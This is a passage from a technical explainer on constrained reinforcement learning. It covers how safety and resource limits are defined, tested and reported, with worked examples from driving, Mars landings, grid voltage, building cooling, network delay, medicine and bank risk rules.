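The same percentage can also describe different claims. *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives a 95% guarantee from 19 test episodes. The guarantee requires a fixed policy, independent starting states and a system with no randomness after the start. The 95% applies to the 19 tests and one further episode taken together. If all 19 tests succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 15%. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with the same confidence would take 59 test episodes, all successful.

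### When conditions change

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* points out that most methods assume a constraint stays valid after deployment. GS and colleagues tested what happens when a robot's sensors and motors become less accurate. One goal-reaching policy failed in about 3% of episodes under normal conditions. Motor noise alone made almost no difference, but noise in both motors and sensors raised the failure rate to 68%. Average reward also fell from about 22 to about 1, so many of those failures may have been unfinished tasks rather than broken limits.

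*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the effect of a change:

Pr(unsafe) ≤ α + L × δ

Here α is the chance of an unsafe state before the change, δ is the size of the change and L is how sensitive safety is to it. If α is 1% and each extra ten pedestrians an hour can add at most half a percentage point, 40 more pedestrians an hour could raise the chance to as much as 3%. The bound assumes that risk changes gradually, which may be wrong for a pavement that suddenly freezes. Using the bound also requires measuring L through tests under changed conditions.

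A robot's own behavior can change the conditions it operates in. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) explains that pedestrians behave differently around a slow car than around one that accelerates, so data from cautious driving can't support a guarantee for a faster policy. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that formal guarantees often don't hold when the underlying system changes.

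Operators therefore need to keep measuring after deployment. The fleet with 12 expected contacts a year should have about one a month. If contacts are independent, the chance of four or more in a month is about 2%, so four would be a good reason to investigate. Operators could detect a rise in battery use much sooner, because every trip provides a reading.

### What to report

A report on a constrained system should state:

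- what one unit of cost means, and the undiscounted total per episode
- the limit, its source, and whether it applies to the average, the worst cases or every episode
- the total cost and cost rate of any training outside a simulator
- how many training runs there were, how the developers chose the final policy, and how many new episodes they tested it on
- the number of violations, an upper bound with its confidence level, and the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes
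- separate results for groups that need their own protection, such as trips past a school
- how well the system did its task in the same tests
- how the testers measured harm, and what their instruments could miss
- the conditions they tested, the assumptions behind any guarantee, and the changes that would require a new test

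## Vehicles, robots, power systems and communication networks

The delivery robot has had to manage charge, contact with people and motor load at once. Engineers in most fields worry mainly about one or two such limits, and each field has its own way of stating them. A car company counts crashes per million kilometres, while a space agency sets a single probability for a whole landing. A building manager wants water temperatures to stay within a range at every moment, and a network operator promises an average delay. Researchers often write all four as a limit on an expected total, which suits an average delay much better than a temperature range that must hold at every moment.

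### Driving

In most papers on learned driving, the cost measures a risk. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) limits a discounted total of safety violations such as collisions and lane departures. A collision is much more severe than a lane departure, so the two need separate limits.

Because collisions are rare, *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) labels each recorded moment with the number of steps until the next cost, up to a fixed maximum, and trains a second model on those labels. The model's predictions can warn the agent of danger early, while the cost and its limit are still measured in collisions.

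#### A crash rate and a safe distance

Companies and regulators usually state crash risk per distance driven. A designer can write a maximum rate r as:

E[collisions] − r × E[kilometres] ≤ 0

Each kilometre then slightly raises the number of collisions the car is allowed, so easy driving can make up for dangerous driving. Suppose r is one collision per million kilometres. A fleet that drives 900,000 kilometres on motorways without a collision and 100,000 in cities with one collision is exactly at the limit, although its rate in cities is ten times the limit. The fleet could also lower its collision rate by taking longer routes. Separate limits for each type of road prevent the first problem, and a limit per trip prevents the second.

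A minimum gap to other vehicles is a different kind of limit, which Kushwaha and colleagues give as an example of a constraint that must hold at every moment. The car can measure the gap continuously, whereas a crash rate takes millions of kilometres to establish. But a driver can break the rule every day without crashing, and a car that always keeps its distance may still get hit from behind. Other drivers can also close the gap by cutting in. No policy can prevent that in ordinary traffic, so a usable rule has to specify how quickly the car must restore the gap. The required gap should also depend on speed, since 60 metres gives a driver two seconds at 30 metres per second but is far too long for a slow queue.

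Time to collision takes speed into account. It is the time until two road users would collide if both kept to their current speed and path. Its weakness is that it becomes infinite when the paths don't cross, however close together the paths are.

#### Weighting collisions by severity

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, limited a cost that takes into account both the chance of a collision and the harm it would do. For each path the simulated car planned, up to two seconds ahead, they estimated the chance of hitting each nearby road user at each moment. They multiplied it by a harm score between 0 and 1 and kept the highest product. Harm to road user A rises with:

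A's collision speed = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × closing speed

Here m_A and m_B are the masses of the two road users. If a 1,500-kilogram car and a 100-kilogram cyclist (including the bicycle) collide at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the cyclist's collision speed is 9.4 metres per second and the car's is 0.6. The harm score is therefore much higher for the cyclist.

The cost of a step combined the average risk to everyone involved, how unequally that risk was shared, and the worst harm anyone might suffer regardless of its probability. Li and Okhrin trained agents on 1,300 traffic scenes that the self-driving company Waymo had recorded in American cities, then tested them on 75 new ones. These are the average risk scores:

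| Training | Risk to others | Risk to own car |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving reward only | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Risk as a fixed penalty | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Risk limit of 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |
| Risk limit of 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.031 |
| Risk limit of 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The scores at each limit varied by about as much as their average, so the differences among the three limits are weak evidence. The improvement over the ordinary reward is more convincing. That reward deducted 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for leaving the road. It therefore treated hitting a cyclist and leaving the road as equally bad. Few people would defend that judgement, but it is easy to miss in a list of penalties.

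Li and Okhrin also trained a "selfish" version that limited only the risk to its own car. It still posed much less risk to others than the agent with the ordinary reward, presumably because a smoother path for one car is also safer for the cars around it. They report that tightening the limit reduced risk in both versions, but the selfish version's risk to others rose from 0.119 to 0.157 before falling to 0.099.

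In one test scene, the car followed a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The agent with the ordinary reward steered to the side until its time to collision was infinite, then overtook with very little room, while the agent with the risk limit stayed behind the cyclist. A cost based only on time to collision would have shown no danger during the overtaking.

The limit of 0.6 has no real unit, though. Steps are a tenth of a second long, so a dangerous approach adds the same possible crash to the total many times. One part of the cost ignores probability altogether. Even the collision "probability" is really a score for closeness:

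score = exp(−D² / 2) if the predicted outlines overlap, and 0 otherwise

D is the distance between the planned position and the other road user's predicted position, divided by the uncertainty in the prediction. The score is 1 when the two positions coincide, even if the prediction is very uncertain, and 0 when the outlines are ten centimetres apart. An operator couldn't convert a score of 0.6 into injuries per million kilometres without calibrating the score against accident records. Li and Okhrin chose their limits to compare levels of strictness, and the scores are good enough for that.

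#### Energy

The energy an electric car uses is a resource, measured in kilowatt-hours. As with the delivery robot's charge, a limit on average use can control the electricity bill but doesn't ensure that the battery lasts for each trip. A car that averages 15 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres over the year may need 18 in winter. A 60-kilowatt-hour battery would then run out before the end of a 380-kilometre trip, which it could complete at the average rate.

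Energy and crashes should have separate limits. Hard braking wastes energy, so an agent with one combined limit would have a reason not to brake hard.

### Robots and spacecraft

One machine can need several kinds of limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of drones that form part of a communication network. The drones must avoid collisions in every state, while limits on delay may apply over a window of time and a limit on battery reserve may cover the whole mission.

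A walking robot needs limits on motor torque, energy use and falls. Torque must stay below the manufacturer's rating at every step, and energy must last until the next charge. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) repeats an earlier survey's distinction between limits with an exact formula that software can check and limits without one, such as the chance of crashing into an unsafe area at each step. Falls are harder to control than torque because a controller can calculate torque and cap it, but can only estimate the chance that the next step ends in a fall.

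The usual approach is to limit the probability that the robot falls during a stated period, such as one shift. Running out of charge can also cause a fall, so the robot should keep enough energy in reserve to sit down.

#### Landing on Mars with a stated risk

Engineers stated an acceptable risk of failure for space missions long before most researchers did so for learned robots. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) describes how ground controllers applied such a limit to the landings of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Before each spacecraft entered the atmosphere, the controllers checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, and used the result to decide whether to correct its course.

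People on Earth can't make decisions for a spacecraft while it is landing on Mars. When the Curiosity rover landed in 2012, the descent took 7 minutes, but a signal took 14 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth. Ono and colleagues therefore wanted spacecraft to manage risk on board. They argue that the people responsible for a mission usually want an explicit limit on its chance of failure, which an arbitrary penalty for failing doesn't provide.

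Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram, in *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*, had already planned a landing and the drive afterwards as four decisions. Their plan minimised the rover's driving while keeping the probability of failure below a chosen limit. Ono and colleagues turned this kind of limit into a sum of indicator costs, which never understates the chance of failure, and found the right multiplier by repeatedly narrowing a range. On a test map with obstacles, limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1% gave failure rates of 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06% over 10,000 simulated runs, which were below the limits but not excessively so.

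They then simulated a landing on a two-kilometre square of real Martian terrain, divided into four million one-metre cells. The lander could correct its aim three times, with some error each time. The goal was to land where the rover would have the shortest expected drive to a given number of scientific targets.

| Limit on failure | Calculated chance of failure | Expected drive | Aims near |
|---|---|---|---|
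| 1% | 0.990% | 637.8 m | Target D |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.8 m | Target E |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.5 m | Target E |

With the limit at 0.1%, the plan used only about a sixth of the permitted risk. The best spot near target D was too dangerous, and the best one near E was much safer than required. A random choice between the two could have used the rest of the permitted risk, as the delivery robot's coin toss did, but it would have shortened the expected drive by less than a metre.

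Reducing risk adds very little driving in this example. At the 1% limit, the multiplier was about 725 metres of driving per failure, or 7 metres per percentage point of risk. Tightening the limit to 0.01% lengthened the expected drive by less than 8 metres. No sensible mission planner would accept an extra 1% chance of losing a rover to save 8 metres, so 1% was a poor limit for this site, even if it would be acceptable elsewhere.

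Even those 8 metres may mostly result from how crashes are counted. The paper's map gives all unsafe landing spots the same value, equal to the multiplier, which suggests that a crashed rover counts as driving zero metres. If so, about 6 of the 8 metres saved at the looser limit come from rovers that crash and never drive.

#### Limits on time and risk together

Ono and colleagues simulated a Moon landing that also involved choosing a route from Earth. Slow routes can take months but use less propellant, and some let the lander come down more steeply, which makes its landing point more predictable. The simulation allowed a 10% chance of failure and limited travel time. Each route's travel time was known in advance, so they deleted the routes that took too long, and only the landing needed a limit on probability. With a ten-day limit, the steepest available approach was 40 degrees and the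 expected drive was 676.5 metres.

Running out of a resource can also be the main risk. *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (2024) plans paths for a solar-powered rover that visits places without sunlight, under a limit on the probability of mission failure. The rover's charge is a resource, and a delay in the dark can use up the charge it needs to return to sunlight.

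### Power and cooling

An electricity grid has to keep the voltage at each point within a range at all times, and equipment ratings and technical standards usually determine that range. Cooling systems have similar limits on temperature. Kushwaha and colleagues list voltage and current among the limits that must hold at every step. A designer who wants to use standard training methods may replace such a limit with one on total violations:

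E[Σ max(0, Vₜ − V_max)] ≤ d

Vₜ is the voltage at step t, and a similar sum covers voltages that are too low. If d is 0, the new limit is as strict as the original, because violations can average zero only if they practically never happen. But for any larger d, the new limit permits violations that the original forbids.

Suppose the maximum is 240 volts and the cost is the number of volts above it, summed over time steps. One step at 290 volts adds 50 to the total, and so do 50 steps at 241. The single step at 290 may destroy appliances on the street, while the 50 steps at 241 probably do no damage. If the designer also sums violations across the grid, a low total can hide dangerous voltage on one street.

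A limit on total degree-hours doesn't distinguish slight overheating over a long period from severe overheating over a short one. In *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026), a data centre's cooling controller gets no thermal penalty while the temperature is within its range, and each training episode is a simulated year. Under a hypothetical limit of 100 degree-hours a year, the data centre could be 0.1 degrees too warm for 1,000 hours or 10 degrees too warm for 10 hours, the second of which might shut down its servers.

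*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, reports the share of time that groups of servers spend between 20 and 40 °C. This is easier to interpret, but it ignores how far the temperature goes outside the range. Servers that score 99% still spend almost 88 hours a year outside it, with no limit on how hot or cold they get. The benchmark also shows why location matters, since its conventional controller wasted cooling on idle servers, so some groups got too much and others too little.

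#### Live trials in two buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the sum. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building company Trane, controlled the machines that chill water for air conditioning at two sites. One was a university campus, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Their controller minimised energy use subject to 59 limits on its actions and 24 limits on what the sensors would read afterwards. Every five minutes, it did the following:

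1. Generate about 100,000 combinations of settings that obey all the limits on actions.
2. For each combination, predict the energy use and the highest or lowest value that each limited sensor reading will reach over a set period.
3. Discard any combination whose prediction, plus a margin for uncertainty, breaks a limit.
4. Usually pick the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but sometimes try another to learn more.

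If the highest temperature over the period is within the limit, the temperature is within it at every moment, so the constraint keeps its original meaning. However, Luo and colleagues note that predicting highest and lowest values makes it hard to use the many learning methods that build up a prediction by adding each step's cost to an estimate of later costs. They instead trained their model directly on the values recorded over each period. They also left out discounting, partly because building managers find a fixed period easier to understand.

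Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and the existing one ran on alternate days, and the team compared hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other, and it kept to the limits on sensor readings about as often as the existing controller did. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the machines were near capacity and the controller had few options.

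The controller sometimes broke those limits. Small violations were acceptable, but the team found it very hard to get managers to quantify how bad each one would be. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and some combinations of limits on actions left no permitted setting, so the team had to revise the limits with Trane. Anyone who sets such limits should first check whether the existing system meets them, because a manager who has never had to write a rule down exactly is likely to get it wrong the first time.

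One limit did concern a total, since the managers wanted the chillers to share the running time evenly over several weeks. In the trial, Luo and colleagues left out the order in which chillers switched on and off, because its effects took much longer to appear than those of the other settings.

#### Evidence since 2022

Evidence from real buildings is still limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the work with Trane as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count cooling in Google's own data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. That may be too strict, since Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one used in those data centres.

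In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan, Zhu and colleagues trained a controller on recorded data. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that the controller saved 14% to 21% of the energy in a working data centre. The same paper mentions Google's figure of a 40% reduction in cooling energy, which later researchers criticised for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the systems and baselines differ. They also measure only the energy saved, so an operator would need separate figures for how often and how far temperatures went out of range.

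*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. It also describes progress in handling the limits. One method learns from existing control data and then corrects unsafe actions before they take effect, which led to far fewer temperature violations than adjusting the reward. Another measures compliance at each server rack instead of assuming a uniform temperature.

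### Communication networks

The field where constrained Markov decision processes grew up is also the one where a limit on an average fits best. In Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2022), in *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, the main example is a battery-powered transmitter that sends packets of data over an unreliable radio channel. At each time slot, it chooses how much power to use:

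minimise average power subject to E[Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_T] / T ≤ q

Q is the number of packets waiting in the queue, and q is the limit. The transmitter can save energy by using high power only when the queue is long or the channel is good. The network runs continuously, so it has no episodes.

The number of waiting packets matters because it determines delay. Little's law, from queueing theory, gives the average delay as the average number of waiting packets divided by the arrival rate. If 100 packets arrive each second and the average delay must be at most 50 milliseconds, the queue can average at most 5 packets.

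In communication networks, the limit often comes from a contract. Altman describes networks that guarantee bounds on each connection's delay, loss and throughput, as long as the sender keeps to its agreed average and maximum rates. Delay is not clearly a risk or a resource, since waiting uses nothing up and usually harms nobody. But it resembles a resource in that short waits can make up for long ones.

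The average also closely predicts the actual outcome here, as it did for Arizona's thousands of road segments. A three-minute phone call at 50 packets a second sends 9,000 packets. If each has an independent 1% chance of being lost, the call will usually lose between about 70 and 110.

#### Learning while the network runs

A transmitter that learns while operating will exceed the limit at first. Singh and colleagues prove that, for their algorithm, the expected total excess over T slots grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. After a million slots, T^(2/3) is 10,000, so the bound on the average excess is about 0.01 packets per slot, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network. Later methods reduce the growth to the square root of T, which is 1,000 for a million slots.

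Under this guarantee, the average excess shrinks towards zero, but the bound on the total excess keeps growing. This is good for a queue, because nobody will notice a slightly longer average wait, but it would be poor for injuries, because the total matters.

#### When the channel is hidden

Dutta, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Delay-Optimal Transmission Scheduling Policies for Time-Correlated Fading Channels*, study a harder version of the problem. Very high-frequency radio links can carry a lot of data, but a person or vehicle in the way blocks them. The transmitter finds out whether the link is blocked only by trying to send something. Between attempts, it updates b, its estimate of the chance that the link is clear:

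b next slot = b × p₁₁ + (1 − b) × p₀₁

Here p₁₁ is the chance that a clear link stays clear, and p₀₁ is the chance that a blocked one clears. If they are 0.9 and 0.3, b is 0.3 after a failed attempt, then rises to 0.48 after one slot of waiting and 0.59 after two. Dutta and colleagues prove that the best policy sends more packets as b passes thresholds that depend on the length of the queue. They use this result to simplify learning, and in simulations their learned policy performed about as well as the best policy calculated with full knowledge of the network.

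Some methods for communication networks minimise the average queue length plus a weighted transmission cost, instead of setting a limit on either. This suits an operator who knows how much energy a shorter wait is worth, but a limit is better for an operator whose contract caps the delay at 50 milliseconds.

A language model can now write this kind of constrained problem. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a system called ARPG set up a scheduling task in which a base station chooses which user to serve and at what power. The base station had to reduce power while keeping the average data rate above a minimum. The resulting policy earned almost as much reward as one designed by experts, and it met the minimum throughout the evaluation. If the average covers all users, however, those with the worst signal need their own minimum.

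#### Deadlines

NYU's *rl network optimization* notes that methods for limiting average delay fall short when each packet has a deadline. Suppose one network delivers every packet in 10 milliseconds, while another delivers 95% in 5 milliseconds and the rest in 105. Both average 10 milliseconds, but if the deadline is 20 milliseconds, the second network delivers 5% of its packets late.

The remedy can still use an average. If each late packet has a cost of 1 and every other packet a cost of 0, a constraint on expected cost limits the share that arrive late. A similar approach from NYU minimises the cost of resources while keeping the rate of on-time delivery above a target.

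The total number of late packets, like the total number of steps in a forbidden zone, doesn't show whether they come one after another. A link that stays blocked for 1.8 seconds loses 90 consecutive packets of a phone call, which is 1% of a three-minute call but much more noticeable than 90 scattered losses. If the packets carry braking signals between cars, the same gap could cause a crash, and the limit on late packets becomes a limit on risk.

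### The fields side by side

| Quantity | Unit | Period | What the limit should apply to | Usual source of the limit | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car crashes | Crashes per million km | All driving on one type of road | The average | Record of human drivers | Risk |
| Gap to the car ahead | Seconds | Every moment | Every step, with time to restore it | Reaction and braking times | Risk |
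| Electric car's energy | Kilowatt-hours | One charge | Every total | Battery capacity | Resource |
| Robot falls | Probability | One shift | The chance of any fall | Record of damage and injuries | Risk |
| Motor torque | Newton metres | Every moment | Every step | Manufacturer's rating | Risk |
| Failed landing | Probability | One mission | The chance of failure | Mission managers | Risk |
| Grid voltage | Volts | Every moment, at each point | Every step | Technical standards | Risk |
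| Cooling temperature | Degrees | Every moment, at each rack or room | Every step, sometimes with small overruns | Building managers and equipment ratings | Risk |
| Transmission power | Watts | Long run | The average | Battery life or energy bill | Resource |
| Packet delay | Milliseconds | Long run | The average | Service contract | Closer to a resource |
| Late packets | Share of packets | Contract period | The average of an indicator | Deadline of the application | Depends on use |

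## Medicine, finance and tax collection

Hospitals, banks and tax offices had limits long before anyone trained agents for them. Drugs have a maximum dose on the label, regulators tell banks how much capital to hold, and tax offices have a fixed number of staff hours each day. A designer can often copy these numbers into the agent's constraints, but still has to work out what and whom each limit protects.

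### Medicine

In a treatment problem, "cost" may mean harm to the patient, the total dose the patient has received, or the staff and equipment that the treatment takes up. These need different limits:

| Cost | Unit | What the limit should apply to | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or a serious reaction | Probability | Each patient, or each group at similar risk | Risk |
| Low blood sugar | Share of time below a set level | Each patient, with a cap on long spells | Risk |
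| Lifetime dose of a toxic drug | Milligrams per square metre of body surface | Each patient's total | Risk, counted like a resource |
| Nurses, beds and monitors | Hours or items in use | Every hour or day | Resource |

#### Harm to the patient

Diabetes specialists commonly advise adults to spend less than 4% of the time with blood glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre, and less than 1% below 54. Both targets are limits on an indicator cost. The 4% target allows just under an hour over one day but about 13 hours over two weeks, and an agent could use all 13 hours in a single spell, which might kill the patient. Over the same two weeks, the 1% target still allows more than three hours in a row at the more dangerous level, so an agent that controls insulin also needs a limit on how long each spell may last.

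The direction of an error also matters. A single cost for out-of-range glucose would treat high and low levels as equally bad, although very low glucose can do harm overnight and high glucose mostly does its damage over years. In the simulated diabetes treatment by Mguni and colleagues, glucose never fell too low, so the 2.2 hours a day it was out of range were presumably spent above it.

Death needs its own limit because a patient who dies adds no further costs of other kinds. Suppose a 30-day treatment has a cost of 1 for each day with severe side effects. A patient who suffers throughout adds 30 to the total, while a patient who dies on day 3 adds at most 3. If the designer limits only side effects, early deaths make the policy look safer.

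Radiotherapy, like doxorubicin, needs a limit on the total dose as well as on the dose per session. A common schedule of thirty 2-gray sessions adds up to 60 gray, and doctors usually try to keep the spinal cord's total dose below about 50 gray.

#### Why an average over patients can hide serious harm

Suppose a hospital allows serious reactions in up to 2% of patients. It treats 1,000 people a year, 50 of whom have weak kidneys. A strong drug causes a serious reaction in 30% of patients with weak kidneys and 0.5% of the others. If everyone gets the drug, the hospital can expect 15 reactions among the 50 patients with weak kidneys and about 5 among the other 950. That is just under 2% overall, so the policy complies.

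The constraint gives the agent no reason to withhold the strong drug from the 50 patients. If that drug yields even slightly more reward than a mild one, the best policy gives it to all 50, because the average stays within the limit. The patients who have a reaction don't benefit from the other 980 or so having none.

A separate 2% limit for patients with weak kidneys would prevent this, but the hospital has to know that the group matters and have enough patients in it to check the result. Even if all 50 got through the year without a reaction, the 95% upper bound on their risk would be about 6%. A stricter rule would block the drug for any patient whose own predicted risk is above 2%. That protects individuals as long as the predictions are good, and they will be least reliable for unusual patients.

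#### What past records can show

Researchers can't let an untested agent experiment on patients, so they often estimate how it would have done from the records of patients whom doctors treated. The usual method gives extra weight to records in which the doctors happened to do what the new policy would do:

weight = (π_new / π_doctors at step 1) × … × (π_new / π_doctors at step T)

Each π is the probability that the policy, or the doctors, would choose the recorded treatment at that step. Multiplying a patient's outcome by this weight corrects for how rarely doctors followed that course, but it doesn't add any patients to the data.

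Suppose a treatment involves ten decisions, and at each one the new policy picks an option that doctors chose half the time. About one record in 1,024 matches the policy at every decision, so a database of 10,000 patients contains about ten matching records. If the policy would kill 2% of patients, there is an 82% chance that those ten records include no deaths. The estimated death rate would then be zero, but the 95% upper confidence bound would be about 26%.

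Some problems remain even with a bigger database. Doctors may give a strong drug to patients who look ill in ways that nobody writes down. The records then show more deaths among patients who got the drug, even if it saves lives, and an agent that learns from them to limit deaths may withhold the drug from those who need it most. Records also contain no outcomes for a dose that no doctor has given, just as a cost model's training data may contain no examples of the harmful event.

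These problems also affect estimates of benefit, but benefit is usually easier to estimate because most patients provide some evidence of it. A rare harm appears in few records or none. Past data can be good enough to reject a policy, or to justify a careful trial in which a doctor approves each decision, but it is poor support for a claim that the policy keeps deaths below 1%.

#### Staff, beds and devices

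A limit on average use is wrong for beds for the same reason as for batteries. Suppose a ward has 20 beds and the policy admits enough people to fill 18 on average. If the number who need a bed follows a Poisson distribution, as is usual for independent arrivals, it will exceed 20 on about 27% of days. Beds left empty on earlier days can't make up for the shortage.

Tec, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning*, therefore put the limit on every step:

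C(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ B(sₜ) for every t

The cost C is the amount of a resource that an action uses in the current state, and B is the amount available in that state. In one application, a hospital has a limited number of wearable monitors to share among patients. In the other, officials may issue a limited number of heat warnings in a season, and the state includes how many they have left.

In their system, a language model proposes several rules in plain English and a reinforcement learning policy picks one. The language model then turns the chosen rule into a decision and an explanation. One proposed rule was to issue a warning above a heat index of 105 °F if at least three warnings remained. Under this rule, the decision was to issue a warning when the index was 107 °F and four warnings remained. Tec and colleagues report that the system's decisions were competitive with those of ordinary deep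 reinforcement learning, and that people surveyed favoured its explanations.

The limits on hospital monitors and heat warnings look alike in the formula, but only the monitor limit is a physical capacity, since an office that has used up its warnings can still send another. The warning budget exists because people may stop paying attention if warnings come too often, which happens gradually rather than at a particular number. An agent with a hard budget that issued its last warning in July would stay silent during a deadly heatwave in late August. Officials should be able to override that. It might be better to estimate how much each warning weakens the next and include that loss in the reward.

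### Finance

Banks have several ways to measure how bad trading losses might be. In banking, exposure is the amount at stake. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio will exceed with no more than a stated probability over a stated period. If the 99% ten-day value at risk is $10 million, the chance of losing more than that in the next ten days is at most 1%. Expected shortfall is the banking name for CVaR, and ruin probability is the chance that the money ever runs out.

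With L as the net loss over a period, and W as the remaining wealth at each step, they become these constraints:

| Measure | Constraint | What the agent knows when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Amount at stake ≤ x at every step | The amount, to a close approximation |
| Value at risk, 99% | Pr(L > d) ≤ 0.01 | An estimate of how often losses exceed d |
| Expected shortfall, 97.5% | CVaR₀.₀₂₅(L) ≤ d | An estimate of how large the worst losses are |
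| Ruin probability | Pr(Wₜ ≤ 0 at any step) ≤ δ | An estimate for the whole path |

The value-at-risk constraint is an ordinary limit on the chance of a high total, with trading losses as the cost.

#### A losing streak that value at risk misses

Suppose an agent bets $1,000 on a fair coin. After each loss it doubles the stake, and it stops for the day at its first win or after seven losses in a row. It gains $1,000 on 127 days out of 128 and loses $127,000 on the other.

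The bad day has a probability of 0.8%, which is below 1%, so the 99% value at risk shows no loss. Expected shortfall captures this loss because it averages over the worst 2.5% of days, which lose $39,000 on average. The bets in this example are fair, so the agent earns nothing in the long run. If they were slightly favourable, training would reward an agent with only a value-at-risk limit for learning the pattern.

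For losses that follow a normal distribution, the 99% value at risk and the 97.5% expected shortfall are nearly equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the average loss. The two measures differ more when extreme losses are larger or more common than a normal distribution predicts, as they often are in markets.

Yinlam Chow and colleagues developed early reinforcement learning methods for limiting a percentile of the cost and for limiting its CVaR. In one of their test problems, a buyer decides at each step whether to accept the current price or pay to wait for a better one. Waiting may save money on average but occasionally lead to a very expensive purchase, so a limit on the tail of the cost gives the buyer a reason to accept a price earlier.

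#### Ruin depends on the path

Value at risk usually measures the loss at the end of a period, but a fund can go bankrupt in June even if its investments would have recovered by December. If a fund's gains and losses are small, independent and equally likely, its chance of running out of money during the year is about twice the chance that it would end the year with none if it could keep trading on credit. A 1% limit on the year-end probability therefore allows a ruin probability of about 2%.

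A designer can limit ruin directly by setting a cost of 1 when wealth first reaches zero and ending the episode there. Geibel and Wysotzki limited failures in a chemical plant in the same way.

Some training software accepts only costs of zero or more, so it can't record a gain as a negative cost. A designer might instead record each losing trade as a cost and each winning trade as zero. Suppose an agent makes 100 trades, losing $10 on half of them and gaining $12 on the rest. It ends up $100 ahead, with a recorded cost of $500. A limit on recorded cost mostly restricts how often the agent trades. To limit net loss, the designer can add the running profit or loss to the state and assign a cost only at the end of the period.

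#### Limits on losses and limits on positions

A bank can tell a trader to hold no more than $5 million of a stock, or to stop trading after losing $100,000. The first rule, a position limit, is much easier to enforce. Software can track the agent's holdings and estimate roughly what the next order will add, so it can block any order that would exceed the limit. Selling the stock frees the allowance. In these respects a position limit works like a limit on a resource.

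A loss limit resembles a remaining budget, except that market moves determine how much of it each step uses. A stop rule therefore reduces the risk of a large loss but doesn't cap the loss. Suppose the trader holds $5 million of the share and the software is set to sell as soon as the loss reaches $100,000, or 2%. This works if the price moves smoothly. But if the company announces bad news overnight and the share opens 8% lower, the loss is $400,000 before anyone can sell.

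Position limits have the opposite weakness. Holdings of $5 million in short-term government bonds and $5 million in a small biotechnology company count equally toward the limit, although the biotechnology holding could lose nearly all its value in a day. An agent that wants the highest return within a position limit will tend to choose the riskier asset. It makes sense to use both kinds of limit, with the position limit set low enough that a plausible overnight fall is affordable.

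#### What the Basel rules require

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes international standards for banks, which each country puts into its own law. The 2008 financial crisis showed that banks held too little capital against trading losses. The committee responded with a new framework, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, which it adopted in 2016 and finished revising in 2019.

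For banks that use their own risk models, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* replaces value at risk with expected shortfall for most market risk. The bank works out the figure in several steps:

1. Calculate the 97.5% expected shortfall every day, over a base period of ten days.
2. Increase it for positions that take longer to sell or hedge. The assumed time is 10 days for the price of a large company's shares and up to 120 days for some credit risks.
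3. Adjust the result to match the worst 12 months for the current portfolio in a history that goes back to at least 2007.
4. Average two versions, one that lets gains in one class of risk offset losses in another and one that simply adds the classes together.

In the second step, the amount grows with the square root of time, so a position that depends only on a 60-day risk counts about 2.45 times its ten-day figure. In the fourth, if the total is $60 million with offsetting between risk classes and $100 million without it, the result is the average, $80 million, so the bank gets half the credit for spreading its risks that it would get under its own model.

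This requires the bank to hold capital in line with its measured risk, but doesn't forbid any particular loss. A bank with twice the capital can take roughly twice the risk. Capital is a resource that trading desks compete for, and the amount each desk uses is an estimate of risk. A designer therefore can't treat a desk's capital like its electricity, because the amount used depends on a model and on what other desks hold. Two desks with opposite positions need less capital together than the sum of their separate figures.

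The estimate is also less reliable than its precision suggests. A year has only about 25 separate ten-day trading periods, and 2.5% of that is less than one period. The rules let banks use overlapping periods, which adds data points but little independent evidence. A learning agent could make the estimate less reliable still by favouring assets that happened to hold their value during the chosen stress year.

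Banking rules still use value at risk for the danger that a borrower or company defaults, at a 99.9% level over one year. The Basel Committee acknowledges that banks can't robustly test such a model against past results, and tells them to rely more on stress tests and similar checks. By the rule of three, showing directly that a yearly failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without a failure.

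#### Where the rules apply

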